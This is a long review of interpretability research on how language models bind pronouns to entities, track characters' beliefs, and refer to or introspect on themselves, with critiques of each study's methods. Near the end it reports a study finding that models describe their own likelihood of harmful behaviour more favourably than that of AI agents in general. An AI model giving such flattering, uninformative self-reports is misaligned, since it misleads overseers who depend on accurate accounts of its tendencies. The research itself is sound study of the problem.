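The similarity score is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no answer in common. The mixture scored 0.95 on average. Position alone scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 from giving every group the same probability.

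### Three hypotheses about the technician

Trinley and colleagues applied both approaches to pronoun fidelity. They tested whether a model retrieves the technician together with the stated pronoun (group binding), repeats the latest pronoun (recency), or uses the pronoun it associates with the job (stereotype). Their ten models came from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families and had 1 to 72 billion parameters. They ran DAS on the six smallest, using only the pronouns "he", "she" and "they" and at most one sentence about a second person.

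They built three diagnostic datasets of 14,400 items each. In the source passages of each dataset, two hypotheses predict the same pronoun and the third predicts a different one. To isolate stereotype, for example, the source passage refers to the technician as "she" and mentions nobody else. Group binding and recency both predict "she", while stereotype predicts "he". If swapping a subspace makes the model answer "he", that subspace carries something other than the pronoun in the source.

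The table gives the IIA for each hypothesis on the dataset that isolates it.

| Model | Group binding | Recency | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| OLMo-1B | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| OLMo-13B | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Gemma-9B | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.95 |

No hypothesis scores highest in every model, and Trinley and colleagues conclude that all three mechanisms are causally active. But they don't report scores for random rotations, so it is unclear how far a score such as 0.58 or 0.52 exceeds what DAS would reach without any real structure.

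A further problem is that Qwen-7B's stereotype score of 0.95 may reflect a general preference for "he". Trinley and colleagues first recorded which pronoun each model prefers for each of the 60 occupations when the passage gives no other information. Qwen-7B preferred "he" for every occupation except nurse, so a subspace that pushed it towards "he" regardless of the occupation would look almost exactly like a stereotype mechanism. A general preference is especially plausible because, when the answer is "they", the model gets only 4 percent of the passages with one distracting sentence right.

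The group binding hypothesis also has a rival, the rule of repeating the first pronoun, which always gives the right answer on RUFF's passages. DAS cannot distinguish two algorithms that predict the same answer after every swap, so the diagnostic datasets would need some passages that begin with the customer. Trying the second rotation that Geiger and colleagues used would also help show whether the subspace holds a link between "technician" and "they" or just the two words.

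The datasets may not separate the hypotheses as cleanly as intended. In the printed examples for group binding and recency, the source passage has no sentence about the customer, yet the label for recency gives a pronoun that does not appear there. If the full datasets follow these examples, some swaps test a different contrast from the one the labels describe.

### Whether the three subspaces are distinct

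DAS might find the same directions for more than one hypothesis, so finding a subspace for each does not show that there are three mechanisms. Trinley and colleagues therefore froze one rotation per hypothesis and tested each rotation on all three datasets. The IIAs for Qwen-7B were as follows:

| Rotation learned for | Binding dataset | Recency dataset | Stereotype dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group binding | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.94 |
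| Stereotype | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Recency | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.53 |

The rotations for group binding and stereotype have similar scores in every column, while the recency rotation has a different pattern. The recency rotation also did best on its own dataset in all six models. Trinley and colleagues conclude that recency has a distinct subspace and that the subspaces for the other two overlap. This is plausible, since both group binding and stereotype connect a pronoun with an occupation.

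The group binding rotation did not rank first on the binding dataset in any of the six models. In Qwen-7B it scored 0.34 there, while a rotation trained on that dataset scored 0.93. DAS therefore seems to find different directions for "group binding" depending on its training data. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) uses one safeguard, estimating tag vectors from half the entities and testing them on the other half. Splitting occupations the same way would show whether a rotation had learned something general about binding or something about particular jobs.

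Similar scores are also only indirect evidence of overlap, because two different sets of directions can produce the same answers. A more direct test would be to remove the stereotype subspace and check whether swapping the group binding subspace still changes the answer. The layers at which DAS worked best provide little evidence, because two of the paper's tables give different layers for the same OLMo models, and in Llama-8B the best layer is the same for all three mechanisms.

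### What the figure of 91 to 99.5 percent measures

The headline result is that a combination of the three mechanisms "consistently accounts for 91-99.5%" of model behaviour. It comes from a formula like the one in *Mixing Mechanisms*. If group binding predicts pronoun $g$, recency predicts $r$ and stereotype predicts $s$, the logit of pronoun $a$ is

$$\text{logit}(a) = w_G\,\mathbf{1}[a = g] + w_R[r]\,\mathbf{1}[a = r] + w_S[s]\,\mathbf{1}[a = s]$$

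Group binding has one weight, while recency and stereotype each have a separate weight for "he", "she" and "they". In the technician passage, the formula adds $w_G$ to "they", $w_R[\text{she}]$ to "she" and $w_S[\text{he}]$ to "he". Trinley and colleagues patched each model's whole residual stream vector and fitted the weights to the resulting output probabilities. They did not use the learned rotations here, so a good fit does not confirm that the model uses the subspaces from DAS.

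The percentages are Jensen-Shannon similarities between 0.915 and 0.995, not the share of answers predicted correctly. Suppose a model gives "they", "she" and "he" probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the formula predicts 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The formula's top pronoun is wrong, but the similarity is 0.99.

High scores are also easier to reach with three possible answers than with twenty. A uniform guess, which gives each pronoun a probability of one third, scores 0.92 against a model whose probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and 0.54 against a model that is certain of its answer. *Mixing Mechanisms* reports the score of a uniform guess, but Trinley and colleagues do not, so their score of 0.915 has no clear baseline.

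They do report how the formula performs without some of its terms.

| Model | Full mixture | Without group binding | Group binding only | Recency only | Stereotype only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.970 | 0.974 | 0.949 | 0.966 | 0.932 |
| OLMo-1B | 0.995 | 0.994 | 0.908 | 0.960 | 0.991 |
| OLMo-13B | 0.953 | 0.975 | 0.959 | 0.946 | 0.928 |
| Gemma-27B | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.898 | 0.926 | 0.915 |
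| Qwen-7B | 0.915 | 0.915 | 0.700 | 0.856 | 0.870 |

Dropping group binding changes the similarity by less than 0.01 in eight of the ten models. The largest loss is 0.024, in Gemma-27B. Recency alone scores at least 0.856 in every model, and stereotype alone scores at least 0.870.

In the OLMo-1B row, the formula may score high without using anything in the passage. This model prefers "he" for all 60 occupations. If the formula used those preferences, its stereotype term adds the same amount to "he" in every passage, so that term alone always predicts the same three probabilities. The stereotype term alone scores 0.991, and all three mechanisms together score 0.995.

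Trinley and colleagues infer that models rely mainly on recency and stereotype and that group binding can add noise. The first inference is uncertain because group binding has only one weight, while recency and stereotype each have three and can also absorb a preference for particular pronouns. A fairer comparison would give group binding three weights too.

The claim about noise rests largely on OLMo-13B, where the similarity rises from 0.953 to 0.975 when the formula omits group binding. This rise does not show that binding interferes with the language model's choice. The full formula becomes the reduced one when $w_G$ is zero, so its best possible fit cannot be worse on the same data. The rise must come from the fitting procedure, or from a difference between the data used for fitting and for scoring.

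The evidence for a mixture is clearer in Qwen-7B, where no single term scores above 0.870 but recency and stereotype together reach the full 0.915. The stereotype is "he" for all but one occupation, so the best supported description is a general preference for "he" combined with repetition of the latest pronoun.

### Disabling the heads that copy pronouns

Trinley and colleagues also looked for the attention heads involved. They expected recency to use token-level heads, and group binding and stereotype to use concept-level heads, which Feucht and colleagues found to copy words as units of meaning. To find the heads, they reversed the order of the technician's and customer's sentences, patched each head's output from one version into the other, and measured the change in the probability of the target pronoun. They then set the highest-ranking heads to zero on 50 new passages and, for comparison,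 equal numbers of random heads.

| Model | Accuracy before and after disabling concept-level heads | Change with random heads | Accuracy before and after disabling token-level heads | Change with random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 1.00, 0.96 (11 heads) | −0.04 | 0.48, 0.76 (21 heads) | −0.04 |
| OLMo-1B | 0.94, 0.16 (11 heads) | −0.07 | 0.80, 0.44 (72 heads) | −0.22 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.80, 0.16 (11 heads) | 0.00 | 0.34, 0.08 (41 heads) | −0.01 |
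| OLMo-13B | 0.98, 0.70 (16 heads) | 0.00 | 0.68, 0.64 (61 heads) | 0.00 |
| Gemma-9B | 0.98, 0.86 (23 heads) | −0.02 | 0.80, 0.64 (49 heads) | −0.03 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.88, 0.30 (29 heads) | −0.07 | 0.46, 0.90 (1 head) | −0.05 |

These accuracies are more reliable than the differences printed beside them. For the token-level heads, the paper reports a gain of 0.40 in Llama-8B and a loss of 0.36 in OLMo-7B, but subtracting the accuracies gives a gain of 0.28 and a loss of 0.26.

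In OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B and Qwen-7B, disabling the concept-level heads did far more damage than disabling random heads. This is good evidence that a small group of heads matters for the answer in these models. In Llama-8B, disabling the concept-level heads did no more damage than disabling random ones. Trinley and colleagues suggest that the concept-level route is more spread out in Llama-8B, but the result is equally consistent with the model having no such route.

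Trinley and colleagues describe the token-level route as distributed over many heads, yet disabling one head in Qwen-7B nearly doubled accuracy. They interpret the gains in Qwen-7B and Llama-8B as a sign of competition, in which disabling the heads that repeat the latest pronoun lets the model produce the correct one.

Their description of the test does not fully support this reading. In the example passage they used when disabling token-level heads, the customer comes first and the technician second, so the latest pronoun is also the right one. Disabling heads that copy the latest pronoun should then lower accuracy, as it did in the other four models. The two gains may instead come from heads that promote the customer's earlier pronoun. Repeating the test with the customer's sentence last would show whether the heads favour the latest pronoun.

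### When mechanisms compete

*Mixing Mechanisms* shows that several ways of retrieving an entity can act at once, with different weights at different positions, though some of the details are doubtful. An answer may therefore not come from a single mechanism that can be classed as special or ordinary. If binding favours "they" and recency favours "she", the answer depends on which is stronger, so a model can have a working binding mechanism and still answer "she".

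If further training makes a model better at pronoun fidelity, the model may have acquired a new mechanism for reference, strengthened its existing binding, or become less likely to repeat the latest pronoun. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by swapping each kind of information separately, before and after training, provided that the rival mechanisms would produce different answers.

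Separating group binding, recency and stereotype cleanly would not show that any of them is specific to pronouns, because the model could use all three in other kinds of text. Researchers could test this for group binding by adapting the transfer experiment with binding tags. They would learn a rotation on passages about technicians and customers, freeze it, and use it to swap the contents of boxes in other passages. If these swaps worked as well as the pronoun swaps, and random rotations did not, the model would be using the same binding mechanism for both.

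## Belief tracking: a social ability built from general parts?

Entity binding could also explain how models answer questions about what someone believes. Psychologists call the ability to work out other people's mental states "theory of mind", and they test it in children with false-belief stories. In the Sally-Anne test, Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes away, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who realises that Sally missed the move will say that she'll look in the basket. In the Smarties test, children have to say what someone who hasn't looked inside a misleadingly labelled container thinks it contains. Children begin to pass such tests at about four to six years old.

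A model might answer "basket" because it inferred that Sally doesn't know about the move. Or it might just retrieve the place the story links to Sally, much as it could retrieve the pronoun linked to the technician.

### Whether models pass, and what passing shows

*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) reviews work in which Michal Kosinski compared 11 language models with children on both kinds of story. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4 solved about as many stories as six-year-olds do. Kosinski argued that the ability had emerged from learning to predict text.

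In 2023 Tomer Ullman showed that small changes to the stories could break this performance. In one story, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", so a person who finds it expects chocolate. If the bag is transparent, the person can see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 failed to adjust its answer in many such cases. Shapira and colleagues stress-tested models in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023) and concluded that the models relied on shallow heuristics. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) gives two stories adapted from that paper. In the first, Natalie puts a ring in box A and leaves the room, and Michal moves it to box B. In the second, Natalie never leaves, so she should look for the ring in box B. ChatGPT got the first right and the second wrong.

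A model could pass every false-belief story by always answering as if the character is mistaken, so a fair test also needs true-belief stories. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022) tested GPT-3 on both kinds. It notes that a model's success could mean either that the model represents beliefs or that the task is a poor measure of that ability.

The failures above come from older models. By October 2026, frontier models matched people on many theory-of-mind tests, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) found that models trained to reason before answering cope better with altered stories. Their reasoning sometimes includes the remark "this is a classic example of a false belief test", which suggests they may recognise the format. The paper's author doubts that this explains the improvement, because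 the models also improved on other types of task.

*Doing Things with Words* (2025) adopts two criteria for a real test of theory of mind. The test must require the model to separate a character's view from its own fuller knowledge of the story, and no simpler process should explain success. False-belief stories meet the first criterion by design, but whether they meet the second depends on how the model reaches its answers.

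### How lookbacks answer a question about two drinks

Prakash and colleagues looked inside Llama-3-70B-Instruct for the process that tracks beliefs, using a set of simple stories called CausalToM. In one story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains. If the question is about Bob's belief instead, the right answer is "unknown", unless the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions. The model was right about 95 percent of the time when the stories didn't mention who could see whom, and 92 percent when they did.

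Prakash and colleagues propose that the model gives each character, container and drink an ordering ID, an internal signal that marks it as the first or second of its kind. The model then finds the answer through a series of steps called lookbacks. In each lookback, it makes two copies of a reference. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier word next to the payload, which is information that may be useful later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later word. An attention head at the later word uses the pointer as its query, finds the matching address among the keys, and brings the payload forward. This is similar to a cloakroom, where the attendant pins one half of a numbered ticket to the coat and gives the guest the other half.

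For the question about Carla's cup, the model needs two lookbacks. A third comes into play when the story mentions who can see whom.

| Lookback | Address | Payload | Pointer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | "Second character, second container", at the word "coffee" | "Second drink" | "Second character, second container", at the end of the prompt |
| Answer | "Second drink", at the word "coffee" | The word "coffee" | "Second drink", at the end of the prompt |
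| Visibility | A label for who sees whom, at the sentence about seeing | Probably the ordering ID of the observed character | The same label, at later words |

The binding lookback retrieves only the information that the answer is the second drink. The answer lookback then converts this into "coffee".

### A patch that produces neither run's answer

To test the answer lookback, Prakash and colleagues used a second story with the order reversed and new drinks. Carla fills a cup with tea, then Bob fills a bottle with water. The question is still about Carla's cup, so the answer is "tea". They copied the vector at the last position of this prompt into the run on the original story, one layer at a time.

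When they patched after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the vector holds the word itself. When they patched between layers 34 and 52, the model consistently answered "beer", although it had answered "coffee" to the original story and "tea" to the second. The pointer explains this result, because Carla's drink comes first in the second story, so the patch carries "first drink" into the original story, where the first drink is beer. If the patch had carried the finished answer, the model would have answered "tea", and if it had carried Carla's name, the model would still have answered "coffee".

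One weakness of this test is that the original story has only two drinks, so a patch that merely stopped the model from answering "coffee" might also have produced "beer". Prakash and colleagues repeated their interventions in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on stories with three characters, three containers and three drinks, and found the same two lookbacks. Disruption alone is less likely to explain this result, because a disrupted model could answer with either of two other drinks.

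If the model uses a binding lookback, swapping the ordering IDs of the characters and containers should not change its answer as long as the change spreads through the model, because the pointer and address both come from these IDs and will still match. When the experimenters tried this, the answer mostly stayed the same. When they swapped the IDs but held the vectors at the drinks fixed, the pointer changed without the address, and the model named the other drink. This worked at layers 20 to 34. A general disturbance of the model would not explain why the answer depends on whether the pointer and address match.

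Lookbacks resemble induction heads, but Prakash and colleagues distinguish the two. An induction head relies on a repeat of an earlier token, whereas in a lookback the model copies one reference to both the place that holds the payload and the place that needs it. The word "coffee" and the end of the prompt can therefore match without any repeated token between them. Lookbacks are more flexible than induction heads as a result, but both could operate on text that has nothing to do with minds.

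### Entity binding with characters

The stories without sentences about seeing hardly require a concept of belief. No drink ever changes, so a character's belief is either true or missing, and "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" has the same answer as "What did Carla put in the cup?" The prompt also states that characters form beliefs only by acting or by observing an action, and that the model should answer "unknown" if the character has no belief about the container. A model could follow these rules by binding each drink to a character and a container, then checking whether both match the question.

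Prakash and colleagues call the lookback "pervasive" and expect it to play a basic role in reasoning about text. But all their experiments used questions about beliefs, so the case for treating the mechanism as ordinary entity binding rests on its resemblance to what other studies found with boxes and similar lists.

They also tested the model on BigToM, an existing collection of stories that does include false beliefs. The pointer and payload had effects at layers similar to those in CausalToM, but the subspaces that carried the pointer were very different. The model seems to run the same algorithm in different directions of its residual stream. This complicates any search for a mechanism specific to minds, because if two sets of belief stories do not share a subspace, failing to find one shared by belief stories and box stories would not show that belief has a special mechanism.

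### The visibility step

To handle the sentence "Bob can observe Carla's actions", the model has to go beyond plain binding and make information about Carla's coffee available when the question is about Bob.

To find this step, Prakash and colleagues patched vectors from a story in which Bob can see Carla into one in which he can't, and checked whether the model's answer changed from "unknown" to "coffee". Patching the sentence about seeing worked at layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer positions worked after layer 31. In the layers between, neither patch worked alone, but patching both together did. We would expect this if one location held the address and the other held the pointer, since changing only one would create a mismatch.

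The visibility lookback may retrieve the ordering ID of the observed character, but this is less certain. Blocking attention to the earlier sentences suggested it, but stories with two characters cannot settle the question. Stories with three characters might, but none of the three models the researchers tested could reliably solve them when the stories included sentences about who sees whom.

Weaker models often get the binding right but fail when a story also requires the visibility step. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right 72 percent of the time on stories without sentences about visibility and 31 percent of the time on stories with them. This gap fits an additional step, but it would also appear if the stories with those sentences were harder for some other reason.

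Steele, Wen and Han (2026) isolated the dependence on seeing more directly in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*. In their stories, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. When the researchers changed whom Carol saw, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer about her belief in 99 percent of cases. When the text stated a belief outright, as in "Anna believes the cup is blue", adding a sentence about seeing did not change the answer.

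Both kinds of belief nevertheless ended up largely in the same subspace. Swapping that subspace changed answers about the cup's real colour almost as effectively as it changed answers about beliefs, so Steele and colleagues describe it as a general slot for values. A different subspace at the end of the question, which they call a router, selected whether the model reported the belief or reality. Removing the belief router from OLMo-2-7B reduced its accuracy on belief questions from 96 percent to zero, while removing the reality router or a random subspace had almost no effect on that accuracy. The model therefore has machinery that separates belief from reality, but the experiments did not locate the step that works out a belief from what the character saw.

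That step might serve relations that don't involve minds. For example, "Bob's list includes everything on Carla's list" also makes Carla's information available under Bob's name. Researchers could write stories with such sentences, ask what is in the cup according to Bob's list, and patch the sentence about lists into a belief story. If this changed the answer from "unknown" to "coffee" as often as patching the sentence about seeing does, the visibility lookback would be a general way to pass information from one entity to another. Prakash and colleagues did not test such a relation.

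Other studies have found parts of a model that look dedicated to belief. *Mechanist* (2026) identifies "belief heads" that form in the Pythia models during training, as the models learn to handle beliefs, and finds such heads in OLMo too. But a part can matter for belief questions without being specific to them. *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (2025) reports that disturbing a tiny set of parameters affects theory-of-mind performance, while random disturbances of other parameters do not. In models with a widely used method of encoding word positions, these parameters affected that encoding, and disturbing them also damaged general language understanding.

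### An outdated picture in place of an outdated belief

Psychologists control for this problem with false-photograph stories, in which a picture goes out of date instead of a belief. Someone photographs a room, another person moves a chair, and the question is where the chair is in the photograph. As in a false-belief story, answering requires keeping the old situation apart from the present one, but it doesn't require tracking what anyone thinks. The match is imperfect, because an old photograph correctly shows the past while an outdated belief is wrong about the present.

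*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) describes how brain researchers use this contrast to look for regions that respond selectively to stories about beliefs. They record brain activity while people read both kinds of story. The picture stories go back to a 1990 study by Zaitchik. The paper builds on work that extends this method to language models. If some of a model's units responded more strongly to belief stories, that would be only correlational evidence. To show that those units are specific to belief, researchers would have to disable them and find that the model could still answer questions about pictures.

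In *Boosting Theory-of-Mind Performance in Large Language Models via Prompting*, Moghaddam and Honey (2023) applied a control of this kind to models' answers, using 16 belief stories and 16 picture stories from brain-imaging research. In one picture story, an architect receives a photocopy of a floor plan that lacks the kitchen door, and someone later adds the door to the original. The question is whether the photocopy shows the door. People found the two kinds of story about equally difficult, answering 87 percent of the belief questions and 86 percent of the picture questions correctly.

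From the oldest to the newest of the four OpenAI models that Moghaddam and Honey tested, accuracy on the picture stories rose steadily. Accuracy on the belief stories fell across the first three models, then rose to nearly 80 percent with GPT-4. This difference may not reflect separate abilities, because much of the fall came from GPT-3.5-Turbo often replying that the story did not give enough information, which counted as an error. Moghaddam and Honey also thought that the picture stories required less inference. In their preliminary tests, stories that required inference but no theory of mind gave a pattern similar to that of the belief stories.

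When the researchers then added two worked examples about pictures to the prompt, with the reasoning written out, GPT-4 and an older model did better on belief stories they had previously got wrong. The test used only four such stories for GPT-4 and six for the older model, and the examples may have helped just by prompting the models to reason in steps. The result is therefore weak evidence that the models handle beliefs and pictures in the same way.

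The closest comparison inside a model uses paintings. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, gave models an object with one colour in reality and another in a painting, a belief, the past or a hypothetical situation. A typical item has a cup that is blue in reality and green in the painting. The researchers used distributed alignment search to find a subspace that switched the answer from the real colour to the alternative in one type of context, then applied it to the others. They measured the transfer as

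$$T = \frac{c - r}{w - r}$$

where $c$ is the share of answers that switch in a new type of context, $w$ is the share in the original type and $r$ is the share with a random subspace. A value of 1 means that the subspace works as well in the new context as in the old one, and 0 means that it works no better than a random subspace. The average was 0.73 in Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.71 in Falcon3-3B. Belief did not stand apart from the other contexts. Paintings were a partial exception, because subspaces learned on them transferred less well.

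Steele and colleagues also compared beliefs and paintings when the model had to infer the colour. In Qwen2.5-14B, a subspace learned on inferred beliefs controlled the answers about inferred paintings almost completely, with a score of 0.996. The subspace holds the result of the inference, so the model may still have reached the two results by different steps.

These results favour a general mechanism, but the paintings were not outdated records of the scene. Each of the basic items also had only one alternative to reality, so a subspace that encoded "give the colour that isn't real" would transfer between all the contexts, even if the model selected beliefs and paintings in separate ways. When the same researchers contrasted a character's past belief with a present one, each router controlled only its own answer, so the sharing may disappear when two alternatives compete.

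No published study appears to have traced lookbacks through false-photograph stories. A useful test would put a belief and a photograph in the same story. Suppose a cup holds beer when a camera photographs it, tea when Carla looks at it, and coffee now. If removing the subspace that selects Carla's "tea" also stopped the model from reporting the "beer" in the photograph, the model would be using the same mechanism for both. If the model could still report the beer, the subspace might be specific to beliefs, or only to Carla. Distinguishing these two possibilities would require a second character and a second photograph, because a mechanism specific to beliefs should be used for both characters but not for either photograph.

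## When the model refers to itself

In a belief story, the model can learn about Carla only from the text. When someone asks a chat model "What do you believe?", "you" might refer to the system that computes the answer, which could have information about itself that no reader of the text has. But the model might also treat "you" much as it treats "Carla". It would then take "you" to refer to the assistant character described in its prompt and training text, and work out what that character would say. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes a view of this kind, in which a model computes many characters and the assistant is one of them.

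A claim that models refer to themselves in a special way can be about information or about machinery. The first kind is the privileged access hypothesis, which Barez and colleagues define as the claim that a suitably prompted model can access internal variables that an outside observer could not reliably recover from its behaviour. The second is that some components help produce the model's answers about itself but not its answers about other speakers. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, a model could predict its own next word by starting to compute it, which uses inside information but no special components.

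Li and colleagues report that in 13 of 25 open-weight models, the internal representations mark the model's own messages as distinct. But following any dialogue requires keeping track of who is speaking, so this mark may be an ordinary speaker tag, like the tag that links an apple to the box it is in. To show that the mark is specific to the model, researchers would have to compare it with the mark on a named character's lines in a script.

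### Controls for the word "I"

Answers about "I" differ from other text in several ways that have nothing to do with self-reference. Each calls for its own matched control.

| Possible explanation | Matched control |
|---|---|
| The text contains words about AI, such as "neural network" | The same sentence in the third person, about another AI |
| Some words are more frequent when models describe themselves | A passage on another subject that uses those words equally often |
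| The training text contains facts about the model | The same question with another model's name |
| The model has learned how AIs in fiction talk | A fictional AI that speaks as "I" |
| Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, has taught a style of answering | A base model, which has had no assistant training |

A single control rarely rules out more than one explanation. For example, a description of a lake lacks both the word "I" and the AI vocabulary of a self-description, so a difference in results between the two descriptions could come from either.

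Language models learn to speak as an AI largely through post-training. *Who Put the I in AI?* sampled 42,500 continuations from Pythia-410M, a small base model, and found only 62 that contained a first-person statement by an AI. Third-person references such as "the chatbot replied" occurred in 29 percent of all base-model continuations. Post-training reverses this balance, by a factor of about thirty. These results do not settle whether a model's answers as an AI draw on anything inside the model.

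Telling a model that it has a different name gives a clearer result. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) used system prompts to tell models that they were ChatGPT, Gemini or another assistant. The models tended to associate good things with the name in their prompt. Since this preference changes with the prompt, it must depend on a referent that the model takes from the text.

### Can a model predict itself better than another model can?

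In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues devised the standard test of privileged access. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour and trained a second model on the same examples to predict the first model's behaviour. If the first model relies only on what it learned from the examples, it should not consistently predict its own behaviour better than the second model does.

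The questions were about simple properties of short answers. For instance, the model had to predict the second character of its response if asked to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If it would answer "Fuji", the right prediction is "u". The researchers trained on 30,000 examples, tested on other datasets, and did not let the models write out reasoning.

| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
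|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5 percent | 31.8 percent (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4 percent | 36.6 percent (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model predicted it, so a difference in general ability cannot explain both results. The wording cannot explain them either, because the questions also addressed the second model as "you", although the correct answers described the first.

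Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from a Claude model. The training included no questions about predictions. Afterwards, GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 percent of the time. This fits their suggested mechanism, self-simulation, in which the model internally computes the answer it would give and then identifies its second character. Self-simulation would give the model privileged information, but it needs only the ordinary computation of an answer and one further step.

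The advantage disappeared on a more practical question, whether Llama would change its answer when challenged. Llama predicted this with 74.5 percent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it with 76.5 percent. Models also failed to predict properties of long outputs, such as the name of a story's main character, perhaps because they can't simulate that much text before they start to answer.

Later tests mostly found no advantage. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue that an accurate report should count as introspection only if the process behind it is more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Someone who learns they have a fever by reading a thermometer has not introspected, because anyone else could read it too.

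The researchers applied this standard to temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a system picks each word from the model's probabilities. Four models wrote a sentence and judged whether their temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the real setting. Models also judged their own temperature no better than other models judged it.

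This is good evidence that the models judged by style, but weak evidence against privileged access in general. Accuracy was no better than chance in any condition, so there was no successful report to explain. Temperature also acts after the network has computed its logits, so the network could detect it only indirectly, from how improbable its earlier words were.

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) studied the probability of a sentence, which the network does compute. They tested whether a model's answers about grammar and likely words predict its own probabilities better than they predict those of a nearly identical model. Across 21 open models, they found no convincing sign of such an advantage. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the cross-training test and had two 8-billion-parameter models predict how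 changes to a prompt would affect an answer. Each model predicted these effects for the other model as well as that model did for itself.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) provides evidence for the opposite view. It replaced a model's explanation of an answer with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation was more useful for predicting its behaviour, even when the replacement came from a stronger model. The advantage also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which do not write out reasoning before they answer. But a model's explanation can help predict its behaviour even if the model has no access to its internal states, because the associations that produced the answer also shape the explanation.

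Unlike these comparisons, *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tests whether it matters that the question is about "you". Blandfort and Pawar first measured how 12 model configurations behaved on nine evaluations, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure in each school subject. They then showed the models the exact test questions and asked for predictions, changing only whether the predictions were about "you" or "capable AI agents in general".

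| Prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| About "you", from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| About "you", from the exact questions | 0.24 |
| About AI agents in general, from the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Average of other models' predictions about themselves | 0.35 |

The last figure overstates the case against self-knowledge, because averaging several predictions removes some of their noise. In a fairer comparison, without averaging, each model's predictions correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour, so they contained almost no information specific to that model. On some evaluations the models behaved alike, so there was little model-specific behaviour to predict, but on others most of the measurable variation was specific to each model.

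The one consistent effect of saying "you" was that models gave lower rates for themselves than for AI agents in general when a high rate meant harmful behaviour. The gap was 9 percentage points with the exact questions and 15 without them. Saying "you" therefore made the answers more flattering but no more informative. The frontier models in the study, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, did not detectably differ from smaller ones in this respect.

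Blandfort and Pawar suggest that Binder and colleagues got a different result because a model computes its answer to a single prompt while processing that prompt, so training can teach it to report a property of the answer. But no single run represents how often the model gives way across hundreds of prompts. The two studies are compatible if models can learn to simulate a short answer but have no general record of their own tendencies.

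### Concepts inserted into the activations

Prediction tests rely on behaviour that an outsider could observe. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, instead created an internal state that left no trace in the text. The method, first reported by Anthropic in 2025, begins by recording a model's activations for a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for other words. This leaves a vector $v$ for the concept, which the experimenter adds to the residual stream at one layer:

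$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the injection. Researchers tell the model in the prompt that they may inject "thoughts" into its activations, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about. A trial counts as a success only if the model reports an injection before it mentions the injected concept, such as "bread". Otherwise it could write the word, notice that it is out of place, and infer the injection from its own output.

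Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the most favourable injection layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, Anthropic's production models never reported one. Base models did no better than their false alarm rate would predict, so this ability seems to depend on post-training.

The simplest objection is that the added vector makes the model say "yes" to anything. Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking the model unrelated questions whose normal answer is "no", and it did not say "yes" more often. But those questions were not about unusual internal events, and the vector might still make "yes" more likely when the prompt raises the possibility of such events.

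Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two large open models. One of them, Qwen3-235B, reported an injected thought in up to 54 percent of coherent answers, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 14 percent. Three quarters of its specific wrong guesses were "apple". The wrong guesses bore no clear relation to the injected concept, which suggests that the model detects a disturbance but not its content.

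The researchers then asked questions whose answers an injected word should not affect. At a layer and strength where Qwen often reported injections, in 29 percent of coherent answers it also said that it could feel hands. In 16 percent, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than the rate for the question about its own thoughts, so a tendency to say "yes" accounts for some of the reports but apparently not all.

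The third-person control is the most relevant to self-reference. Lederman and Mahowald injected a concept into Qwen while it processed a transcript of a conversation with another model, then asked whether the other model had received an injection. Qwen had no evidence about this, yet at many layers it answered "yes" as often as it did when asked about itself.

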